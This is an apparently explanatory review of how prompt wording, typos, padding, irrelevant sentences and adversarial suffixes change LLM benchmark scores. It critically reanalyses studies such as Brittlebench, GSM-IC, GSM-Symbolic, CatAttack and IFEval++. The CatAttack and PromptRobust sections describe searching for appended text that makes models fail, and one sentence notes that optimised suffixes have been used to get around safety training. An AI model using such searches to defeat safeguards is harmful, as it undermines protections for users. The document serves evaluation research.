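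On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. The scores on unchanged prompts are suspiciously low, since other researchers measured about 95% for both models on the same benchmark. Something in the set-up must have lowered these scores a lot, and changing the prompts may have made that problem better or worse.

#### Combined changes

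Real prompts often have several faults at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions with pairs of changes and found that accuracy fell by up to about 45 points. The order of the two changes mattered, and the second rarely undid the harm of the first. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, they also varied how often each change occurred. More typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily, and more quotation marks lowered it sharply, but more spaces or line breaks made little difference.

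#### Brittleness scores

The brittleness score is the share of the variance that comes from differences between versions of the same item. It was about one half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. MMLU and GPQA had scores above one half. On the other four multiple-choice benchmarks, differences in difficulty between questions accounted for more of the variance than differences between versions did.

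Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know the material in MMLU and GPQA about equally well, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing also raises the brittleness score and is another possible cause, at least for GPQA, whose science questions are very hard.

#### Step-by-step reasoning

Writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Without reasoning, typos, missing common words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points, about 15% less than without reasoning. These drops are smaller than those in the main table, perhaps partly because the researchers left out questions where they could not extract an answer from the reasoning.

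They also had GPT-5 grade the reasoning and found that the reasoning was slightly worse on perturbed prompts and better when the final answer was correct. They conclude that reasoning protects a model only if the perturbation leaves the reasoning intact. GPT-5 had the correct answer while grading, which weakens the evidence for a link between good reasoning and correct answers. Its instructions were to ignore whether the model was right, but the answer could still have influenced its grades.

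### Effects on model rankings

In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open-weight models on a benchmark in 63% of cases. Padding disturbed the ranking most. Without worked examples, the rankings before and after the change had an average correlation of 0.63 for added line breaks and 0.67 for added quotation marks, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

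The model ranking is much more stable when the six multiple-choice benchmarks are averaged. Nine of the 15 changes don't affect it, and each of the other six swaps just one pair of adjacent models. For example, quotation marks put Qwen3 4B ahead of Qwen3 8B, and all three kinds of paraphrase put Llama 3.1 70B ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which had led by 1.7 points. Wording is therefore a greater concern when comparing models on a single benchmark than on an average of several.

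Large changes in rank often reflect small differences in score. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt moved some of the 15 models by up to seven places in the overall ranking. The median model's score varied by 0.034 across prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking, where a change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to move a model past several others.

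Tests with images show a similar pattern. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven models on questions about pictures, using 48 equivalent layouts. On two of the five benchmarks, the same model came first in every layout, while those below it changed places. On two others, no model kept a steady rank.

When an LLM judges models' answers, the wording of the judge's prompt can change the models' ranking, even if every model receives the same prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an LLM judge score four models' answers to factual questions, using five wordings of its instructions. Models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, so chance may explain some of these changes. Rewording the judge's prompt hardly affected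 how often the judge agreed with people.

### Why paraphrases do so little harm

A paraphrase that changes nearly every word in a question can lower the score less than a few typos do. One reason may be that typos break familiar words into unusual tokens, while a good paraphrase replaces them with other familiar words.

The paraphrases may also be easier to read than the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o standardizes the language, or that models do better with text written by a model. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) supports the first idea. It found that texts rephrased by a Llama model had much lower perplexity than the originals, meaning a language model could predict them more easily. The rephrased texts also varied less in sentence length. Neither finding proves that predictable questions are easier to answer.

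Human rewording may do more harm. Romanou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace in which models consistently did worse when people had reworded the instructions. *Say It Another Way* (2025) generated paraphrases modelled on real users. The best of its nine open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, lost about 1 point or less on a test of social bias and 1 to 2.5 points on MMLU. Several of the other models scored close to chance on the original questions, so their stable scores are little evidence of robustness.

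Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of their answers but had no measurable effect on their accuracy. A hospital that needs the same diagnosis however a doctor words the question therefore cannot rely on average accuracy.

Some paraphrases of a prompt cause a model to give wrong answers, and they are hard to recognize. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained one model to write such paraphrases for another. Those that caused wrong answers were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that did not, so keeping prompts short and simple is not enough to avoid the problem.

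Some older models also lost more. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on reworded questions from ARC. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on questions paraphrased by GPT-4o mini, and only a small fraction kept a stable score. Scores tended to be slightly more stable on newer benchmarks, though the correlation was weak (0.28). This would fit with models having memorized some of the older questions in their original wording.

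### Rewriting that changes the task

Rewording the instruction for a whole task can have larger effects than rewording one question, and it can help or harm performance. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) had a specially trained GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 120 tasks in 26 ways each. They tested Llama 3 70B and 8B, Command R+, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 7B, using 200 examples per task. The median gain from paraphrasing was 1.16%, and the median loss was 0.87%.

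The effects depended on the model and the task. Changes such as swapping one modal verb for another improved Command R+'s summaries by 23.6% but made Llama 3 8B's 16.4% worse. Longer or more complex prompts did no better or worse, and successful paraphrases were not generally closer to a large sample of the kind of web text used to train models. Choosing the best version of the prompt for every task would have raised Llama 3 8B's results by 21.1%, enough to overtake the 70B model. Part of that gain must be luck, because it comes from picking the best of many scores.

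Some of the gains came from changing the request. In one example, "Determine how people feel about this text" became "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral." Only the new instruction lists the permitted answers. A model that does better with the new wording has benefited from extra information, and its earlier failures may have been reasonable responses to an unclear instruction.

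In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study with the same difficulty. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two with unrelated background, two in a different style, two vaguer versions, and two with typos and messy punctuation. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the responses from 1 to 100.

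Their main finding is that instructions with higher average scores also had less variable scores. They fit a line to the results:

mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line explains 70% of the differences in mean score, and Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law. However, a scale with a maximum produces much of this pattern automatically. Suppose all 11 responses to an instruction score 95, so the standard deviation is zero. If one response fails and scores 15 instead, the mean falls to about 88 and the standard deviation rises to about 23. Because a single failure changes both numbers, the correlation doesn't require any deeper link between good prompts and robust ones.

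The scoring method also added variation. The judge scored all 11 responses together and had instructions to give different scores for even subtle differences in quality, so equally good responses would probably still have received a range of scores. The judge also compared every response with the *original* instruction. When the vaguer version was less strict, a response could lose points for doing something that version allowed.

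Xie and colleagues then built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. On programming tasks, it reduced the standard deviation of the judge's scores from 13.0 to 7.7 and raised the mean from 77.2 to 83.2. On creative writing, it reduced the standard deviation from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean fell from 78.9 to 72.6. In one of their examples, a request for a list-sorting function becomes a request for a particular sorting method, QuickSort. Responses will vary less if the prompt leaves fewer choices open. Adding this kind of detail is useful for someone who knows exactly what they want, but it doesn't make the model any less sensitive to wording.

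Changing answer options can alter a task even more directly. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They added typos, replaced answer options in multiple-choice questions and changed the constraints in IFEval prompts, such as asking for four responses instead of two, but did not test paraphrases. The IFEval changes lowered scores by 2.85% on average, though this may be only because the new requirements were harder to meet.

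Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly improved most models' accuracy on three of the four multiple-choice benchmarks. This is plausible if the models could easily dismiss the new option, because they then had one fewer tempting wrong answer. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" caused the largest losses. This changes the right answer and requires the model to reject every other option, so it tests a different skill from choosing the best answer on a list. On the fourth benchmark, MuSR, replacing the correct option raised accuracy. Many of its questions have only two or three options, and the models tended to choose "None of these" whether or not it was correct.

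### Results on newer models

Studies of models released after Claude Opus 4.5 cover narrower tasks than Brittlebench. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared headings and lists, tables, plain text and prose as layouts for very long prompts. No layout was best throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with prose at 256,000 tokens and with plain text at 512,000, and the best layout for Gemini Flash also changed between those lengths. As in 2023, a layout that works well in one setting may work badly in another.

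A prompt that doesn't suit a model can still have a large effect on its score. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with the standard prompt, which includes worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored at least 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt without examples, that fell to 45.5%. The two prompts differ in content as well as layout, but the low score with the standard prompt did not reflect the model's ability.

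*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that paraphrasing alone had little effect on models' decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 questions, and two other models checked the rewrites and accepted 262. None of the four models tested behaved measurably differently on the accepted rewrites.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave four recent models a choice between a 50% chance of winning 20 units of an invented currency and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 units. From repeated choices, the researchers estimated the guaranteed amount at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, for instance by changing "50% chance" to "5 in 10 times". The table shows how far the estimates varied after the researchers excluded the most unusual fifth of the results.

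| Model | Variation across rewrites, in units |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.860 |

The paper's figures show that Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although the text describes it as the most stable. Changes in wording hardly affected the other three.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these models calculate the average payoff, half of 20, and compare it with the certain amount, which would give the same result however the question is phrased. In support of this, they found that choices were less stable in realistic scenarios where the prompt did not settle which rule to follow. When the prompt stated a clear limit, such as closing a bridge if a measure fell too low, rewording again made little difference. The near-perfect stability may therefore apply only to tasks with one obvious method.

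Creative writing has no such method, and wording did affect the newest models' output there. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how novel it is. The next table gives the mean scores for the original request and five rewordings.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 3.07 | 2.16 | 3.20 |
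| A | 6.57 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 5.40 |
| B | 3.80 | 2.53 | 2.00 | 3.80 |
| C | 4.50 | 5.07 | 2.27 | 5.07 |
| D | 3.97 | 2.13 | 2.97 | 4.10 |
| E | 3.93 | 4.27 | 1.80 | 4.13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads outright only with the original request and version A. With the other four wordings, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash equals or beats it. Each model wrote only ten responses per rewording, so many of these changes may be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the effect of version A, which raised all four models' scores by at least a point. Its wording, "picture an organism" on "a planet other than Earth", may have led the models to invent stranger creatures. For an open-ended request like this, a seemingly harmless rewording can change what counts as a good response.

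## Irrelevant sentences and adversarial suffixes

A tester can also add irrelevant text to a request without changing its original wording. The measured harm depends heavily on how the tester chooses that text. In a 2026 test, three commercial models lost at most two points when a maths problem contained a clearly irrelevant fact. The worst results come from sentences that researchers chose because they had already caused failures, or from facts that were arguably relevant.

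### Four ways to choose the text

| Added text | Example | How the tester picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | "um", "you know" | In advance, as harmless |
| Irrelevant sentence | My neighbour has just painted her fence. | In advance, often from a template |
| Random characters | x7Qm2LpR9d | With a random generator |
| Adversarial suffix | Any appended text that has made the model fail | By trying many candidates and keeping the harmful ones |

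Testers choose filler, irrelevant sentences and random characters without looking at the model's answers, so the failure rate estimates ordinary robustness, meaning how often the model fails when such text happens to be in the prompt. They choose an adversarial suffix by keeping text that makes the model fail, so the failure rate estimates a worst case, meaning how often someone looking for a failure can find one.

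Averaging the failure rate from a test that adds one irrelevant sentence per problem with the rate from a search that tries many gives a meaningless number, because the second rate depends on how long the search runs. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of failing with any irrelevant sentence. A test with one sentence per problem will find a failure rate of about 2%. A search that tries up to 20 sentences per problem will find a failure on 33% of problems, and one that tries up to 100 will find a failure on 87%.

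### Tautologies and random strings

The PromptRobust benchmark by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, which searches for harmful edits to a task's instruction, included two kinds of appended text, tautologies and random strings. The tautologies were "and true is true", the same phrase repeated five times, and "and false is not true". The random strings were 50 sequences of ten letters and digits. From each set, the researchers kept the candidate that lowered the score most, so even the random strings were chosen by a small search. The table shows the average share of the clean score that each model lost.

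| Model | Worst of 50 random strings | Worst of 3 tautologies |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 64% | 29% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34% | 20% |
| ChatGPT | 7% | 6% |
| Flan-T5-large | 4% | 18% |
| UL2 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4 (text chosen for ChatGPT) | −2% | 3% |

The effect also varied by task. Averaged over the models, the tautologies lowered scores by 25% on one task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, but by only 2% on a reading test.

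These losses are partly due to chance, because each is the largest of several drops. ChatGPT answered at most 200 samples per dataset. If each string flipped 5% of 200 results at random, half in each direction on average, the worst of 50 strings would still appear to lower the score by about 3.6 points, and the worst of three tautologies by about 1.3. Chance could therefore explain a good part of ChatGPT's 7% loss, but not Vicuna's 64% loss.

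Some additions helped. In one case, adding "and true is true" made a model put more weight on the important words in the question, and it then answered correctly.

### Irrelevant facts in maths problems

The best-known early test with irrelevant sentences is GSM-IC, from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K and made many versions of each, adding one irrelevant sentence per version. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence might say how far her neighbour travels to the bus station, or give the shoe size of someone called Ada. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences did not affect the answers.

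With one worked example of step-by-step reasoning in its prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was off-topic (80.7%). Codex solved every sampled version of only 6% of the 100 problems, but this share was bound to be low because each problem had about 40 versions.

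Part of the 22.6-point drop probably comes from the choice of problems. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, whereas on a broader GSM8K sample the model solved just 60.3% with the same prompt. If a model solves some problems only narrowly, almost any edit will turn a few passes into failures, and a set with hardly any failures has few that an edit could turn into passes. A control group with harmless rewordings would have shown how much of the drop came from this selection.

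When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Codex for each altered problem, at least one answer was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 88.1%, from 72.4% with a single answer. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised single-answer accuracy to 77.8%.

#### Facts that may be relevant after all

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by Apple researchers, reported that accuracy fell by up to 65% when math problems included facts that seemed relevant but were not. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The study concluded that models probably match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

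*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a re-test from March 2026, suggests that the drop may instead come from distractors that are not truly irrelevant. Apple had not released the altered problems, so the re-test used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distractors, 945 of which were usable. With all 945, the drop was close to the original one. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which is within the range of chance.

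One rejected distractor said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A distractor like this makes the answer key wrong, because a careful reader would change the total. A model that does the same has not been distracted.

The check may also have removed some fair distractors. GPT-5.5 rejected last month's sale price as ambiguous but accepted a worker's days off in an earlier month, although both concern a period the question does not ask about. Language models may also be more likely to call a sentence ambiguous if it would mislead them, in which case the check removes the hardest distractors. A second checker, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the distractors instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. This makes the result more convincing, but the tests covered only short school problems and three models.

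Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, reduced the ambiguity by building each problem from a graph of quantities. The graph shows which quantities the answer depends on, so they could add others that don't affect it. The models they tested still made more mistakes with the added quantities, both in choosing the steps and in the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, even on kinds of problems not in the training data.

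*DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to maths problems in Bengali, and small models still lost a lot of accuracy. Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. Models trained to reason lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the problem's subject, much like the on-topic sentences in GSM-IC.

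#### How added text affects the answer

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple problems with misleading numbers added. The model attended much more to the added text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the text distracting the model, but it's also possible that the model attends more to the extra numbers when it is already failing to solve the problem.

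*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured the score that models give the correct next token before choosing one. Unrelated or random text lowered this score slightly in every model tested except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Related text could help. When asked to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence showed that the answer should be the name of a language, though it did not contain the answer itself.

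### CatAttack

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would make reasoning models fail on any maths problem. Their method, CatAttack, became known for one of these sentences, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives.

Searching directly on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers started with DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that does not reason at length before answering. GPT-4o added text to a problem, V3 answered it, and an LLM judge compared the answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. The researchers then gave the altered problems that V3 got wrong to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and checked R1's failures by hand.

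| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Original sample | 2,000 |
| V3 solves the clean problem | 1,618 |
| V3 fails within 20 attempts | 574 |
| R1 also fails | 114 |
| The altered problem still means the same | About 68 |
| R1's answer differs from the human solution | About 55 |

About 20% of the failures on V3 transferred to R1, but only about half of those were clear errors on an unchanged problem. Chance probably contributed at the earlier stages too. If V3 had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each attempt, it would fail at least once on about 35% of problems in 20 attempts, the same rate the researchers found. Running V3 up to 20 times on the clean problems would have shown how many of the 574 failures depended on the added text.

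#### Relative and absolute increases

From the remaining cases, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that did not depend on a particular problem. They tested these sentences on 225 new problems, running each prompt several times. The next table shows the error rates for R1 and for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output. The rates for single sentences are calculated from the reported multiples.

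| Added sentence | R1 errors | R1 multiple | Distilled model's errors | Distilled model's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.0 | 2.8% | 1.0 |
| Advice to save 20% of earnings | 2.6% | 1.7 | 5.5% | 1.94 |
| Cat fact | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3.5% | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 3.0% | 2.0 | 3.5% | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 4.5% | 3.0 | 8.0% | 2.83 |

The paper's summary gives an increase of more than 300%, but going from 1.5% to 4.5% is a tripling, which is an increase of 200%, or three percentage points. R1 still solved more than 95% of the problems. The summary also says that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in these results it had no effect on R1 and only a small one on the distilled model.

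According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, some models tested in the later conference version became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly on 1,000 GSM8K problems. That percentage alone doesn't establish how often the models were wrong, since eight times the original rate could mean a rise from 0.5% to 4% or from 5% to 40%.

#### What repeated sampling could explain

The "any of the three" row counts a problem as failed if any sentence leads to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.5%, three attempts at the clean problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time, close to R1's 4.5% with the added sentences. For the distilled model, the figure would be about 8.2%, slightly above its 8.0% with the added sentences.

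Errors are not independent, because the model is likely to fail a hard problem more than once. Based on the single-sentence rates, R1 would fail with at least one of the three sentences on 6.9% of problems if the failures were independent. The actual rate is 4.5%, which implies that many of the failures fall on the same problems. With the same overlap, three attempts without added sentences would produce at least one error on about 2.9% of problems. By this rough estimate, repeated sampling accounts for about two-thirds of the combined failures, and the added sentences account for the rest.

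The single-sentence results don't have this problem, and two of them show more errors in R1. But the question about 175 hints at the answer, and a user who writes it may have a reason to expect that number. In one geometry problem, R1 reached contradictions in its working and answered 175 because the prompt had suggested it.

The savings advice can also look relevant. In one example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and recovers the cost in ten months. The correct answer for her monthly revenue is $4,000. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625, which would be correct if Kim saved 20% of her profit and used the rest to recover the cost. The model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem.

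#### Longer answers

Added sentences can also make responses longer, and therefore more expensive, even when the answer is correct. The table shows how often responses were longer than the response to the clean prompt by a given factor.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
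| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Reasoning models' responses also vary in length when the same prompt is repeated, and these figures do not subtract that variation. If response length typically varied by about 30% either way, 17% of repeat responses would be over 1.5 times as long as the first and 5% would be over twice as long. Those percentages nearly match o3-mini's first two figures. Variation of that size cannot explain the distilled model's figures, since about one in seven of its responses was more than four times as long. Its response length would have to vary far more from run to run.

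### Old suffixes and new searches

A model that handles every suffix on a published list may still fail on one found by searching against that model. In PromptRobust, the random strings that most damaged Vicuna's performance had almost no effect on ChatGPT, but ChatGPT lost 7% of its score with strings chosen for it. Some of that loss may be due to chance, as explained above, but a tester who used only Vicuna's strings would have seen no sign of weakness.

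Training on a list has similar limits. Weights & Biases report that, in the later version of CatAttack, training made some models more robust to the sentences they had seen, but new sentences still caused errors. Once a list is public, a model may score well on it only because its developer trained on it. This matters beyond maths problems, because researchers have also used optimised suffixes to get around models' safety training.

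The failure rate on an old list is therefore at best a lower limit on the worst case. To estimate the worst case for a new model, a tester has to run a new search on it and report the number of attempts. The tester should also give the clean prompt the same number of attempts, so that ordinary random errors do not count as successes for the search.

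## Varying instructions that a program can check

A program can count the words in a response or search it for commas, so a tester doesn't need a human grader or LLM judge to check requirements like these. The tester can also change a requirement and update the check to match. IFEval is the best-known benchmark of this kind. GPT-5 scores 95.9% on its original prompts, but 78.4% when it has to pass all ten related versions of each prompt. Only part of this drop comes from sensitivity to wording.

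### How IFEval checks a response

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* because human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and an LLM judge may be biased or make mistakes. IFEval has 541 prompts, each containing one or more constraints drawn from 25 types in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
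| Keywords | 4 | Leave out certain words |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Content | 2 | End with a postscript |
| Format | 6 | Put the whole response in JSON |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Capitals | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

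Each prompt comes with settings for the checking program. For the blog post about sleep, the settings are "at least" and 400, so the program checks that the response has at least 400 words. *GAPO* (2025) describes a strict check and a loose one that tolerates common variations, such as an opening line before the answer. Testers can report the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint, or the share of all constraints met. A response that meets two of three constraints fails under the first measure but adds two met constraints out of three to the second. Dong and colleagues use the strict check and require a response to meet every constraint.

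The program does not check the content, so 400 random words would pass when the prompt asks for a blog post. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that IFEval scores can therefore overstate a model's ability.

Some of the original prompts and checks were also faulty. One prompt asked for at least four "#" characters, but the program could count only letters from a to z. Another told the model to avoid commas but also to repeat, word for word, a request that contained commas. Dong and colleagues list 49 revised prompts, about 9% of the benchmark. Most needed only a small clarification, such as stating that the response should be in English. The paper's scores are for the corrected prompts, so they are not strictly comparable with scores on the original set.

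The best models scored near the maximum, so researchers looked for harder tests. One approach is to add unfamiliar constraints. IFBench, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes as newer and more challenging, has 58 types of constraint. Dong and colleagues instead kept IFEval's 25 types and varied the prompts.

### Ten versions of each prompt

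Their benchmark, IFEval++, appeared in December 2025, and Dong and colleagues published it at the ACL conference in July 2026. It keeps each of the 541 original prompts and adds nine cousin prompts written by a language model, three of each kind:

- **Rewordings** keep the task, the numbers and the format requirements.
- **Distractors** add an unscored format requirement that should be compatible with the original constraints.
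- **Changed constraints or tasks** alter a value, such as the word limit, and update the check. If a constraint has no adjustable value, as with JSON, the model writes a new task with the same constraint.

Only the rewordings keep the original meaning. A distractor gives the model more to do at once, and a changed constraint or task is a new request. The researchers describe the differences as subtle, but they tell the writing model that changed tasks and constraints should typically be more challenging, and that successive constraints should be increasingly difficult. A model that passes the original but fails a version with a distractor or a changed constraint or task may be inconsistent, or the new version may be beyond its ability. The all-ten score therefore measures the breadth of a model's skills as well as its consistency.

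GPT-5-mini checked every new prompt against the settings and the code of the checking program, and rejected the prompt if they did not match or if two requirements conflicted. To test this validity checker, Dong and colleagues had a model insert errors. The validity checker caught 898 of 900 errors in the set they used to refine it and 2,997 of 3,000 in another set.

These figures are impressive, but deliberate errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by accident. Even a few missed errors would matter because one faulty version can spoil a whole item. If 2% of the new prompts were faulty, about 17% of the items would contain at least one. GPT-5's 78.4% does show that most of the prompts are valid, as the researchers argue, but faulty prompts could still account for a good part of the other 21.6%.

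### Results for 46 models

The researchers tested 20 proprietary and 26 open-weight models, using greedy decoding by default. The table shows the percentage of items that each of four models passed. In the three middle columns, an item counts as passed only if the model passed the original and all three versions of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With distractors | With changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
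|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Rewordings lowered all four models' scores the least. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points when it had to pass three rewordings as well as the original, compared with 9.4 points for distractors.

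The paper's best-known figure, a drop of up to 61.8%, is relative. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, which is 35.8 points, or about 62% of its original score. GPT-5's published drop of 18.3% is also relative, and equals 17.5 points. The 61.8% drop is from passing one prompt to passing ten, six of which add to the request or change it, though *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* cites it as a drop in IFEval scores caused by reordering or rephrasing.

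Newer models generally did better. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% on all ten versions, while its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 57.1%. Gemma-3-IT-27B rose from 17th to 7th place among the open-weight models, but the size of this rise is uncertain because the models in 2nd to 8th place scored between 63.4% and 61.2%, and with 541 items each score has a standard error of about two points.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed the system prompt, the general instructions that come before a user's request. Asking the model to adapt its responses to a particular persona lowered the all-ten score by up to 8.2%. Telling the model that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

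### How much comes from requiring ten passes

If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. Its actual score is 12 points higher, so its failures must cluster on certain items. The same calculation gives 44% for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 71.0%.

Results by constraint type show some of this clustering. The first column of figures appears to be GPT-5's average over all ten versions, although Dong and colleagues label it standard accuracy. The last column is calculated from that average.

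| Constraint | Average pass rate | All ten passed | All ten if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a title | 99.5% | 97.3% | 95% |
| Answer in a given language | 98.3% | 83.3% | 84% |
| Keep to a word limit | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| Repeat the request first | 93.5% | 67.5% | 51% |
| Use JSON | 88.8% | 52.9% | 30% |
| Use only capitals | 80.4% | 44.0% | 11% |

GPT-5's failures on word limits cluster strongly, which suggests that a few of those items are hard for it in most versions. Its failures on the language constraint are scattered, so they look more like the result of occasional errors or of faulty versions of different items.

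The JSON results may also reflect faulty prompts. The percentages imply that 17 items had this constraint, and six very different models each passed all ten versions of nine to eleven of these items. Some of the added format requirements may have conflicted with JSON, although the validity checker had instructions to reject such cases. Alternatively, the same items may be hard for all six models.

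For a better comparison, the researchers ran each original prompt ten times on four models, with random sampling at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Original, once | Original, all of ten runs | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Repeating an identical prompt produced more than half of the total fall for the three Qwen models and about 30% of it for Llama. This split is rough because the test with ten versions used greedy decoding, which left little random variation between runs, but a large part of the fall can occur without any change to the prompt. The remaining 12 to 18 points reflect a mix of sensitivity to wording, harder requests and any faulty versions. The researchers did not report this comparison for GPT-5.

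### Changing only the word limit

The pilot experiment with word limits avoids some of these problems because it changes only the number and the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around"). GPT-5-mini turned the 48 prompts into templates, and a program filled in 76 limits with each relation, which gave 10,944 prompts. The success rate of Qwen3-8B fluctuated sharply between neighbouring limits, most of all with "around". The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

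Each point on these curves is based on 48 responses. If a model passes 80% of them, the standard error is about six points, so a small jump between two limits could be due to chance. The larger jumps are better evidence that the model controls length imprecisely. Someone who needs at most 600 words could ask for 550 to leave room for error.

### Attempts to make models more reliable

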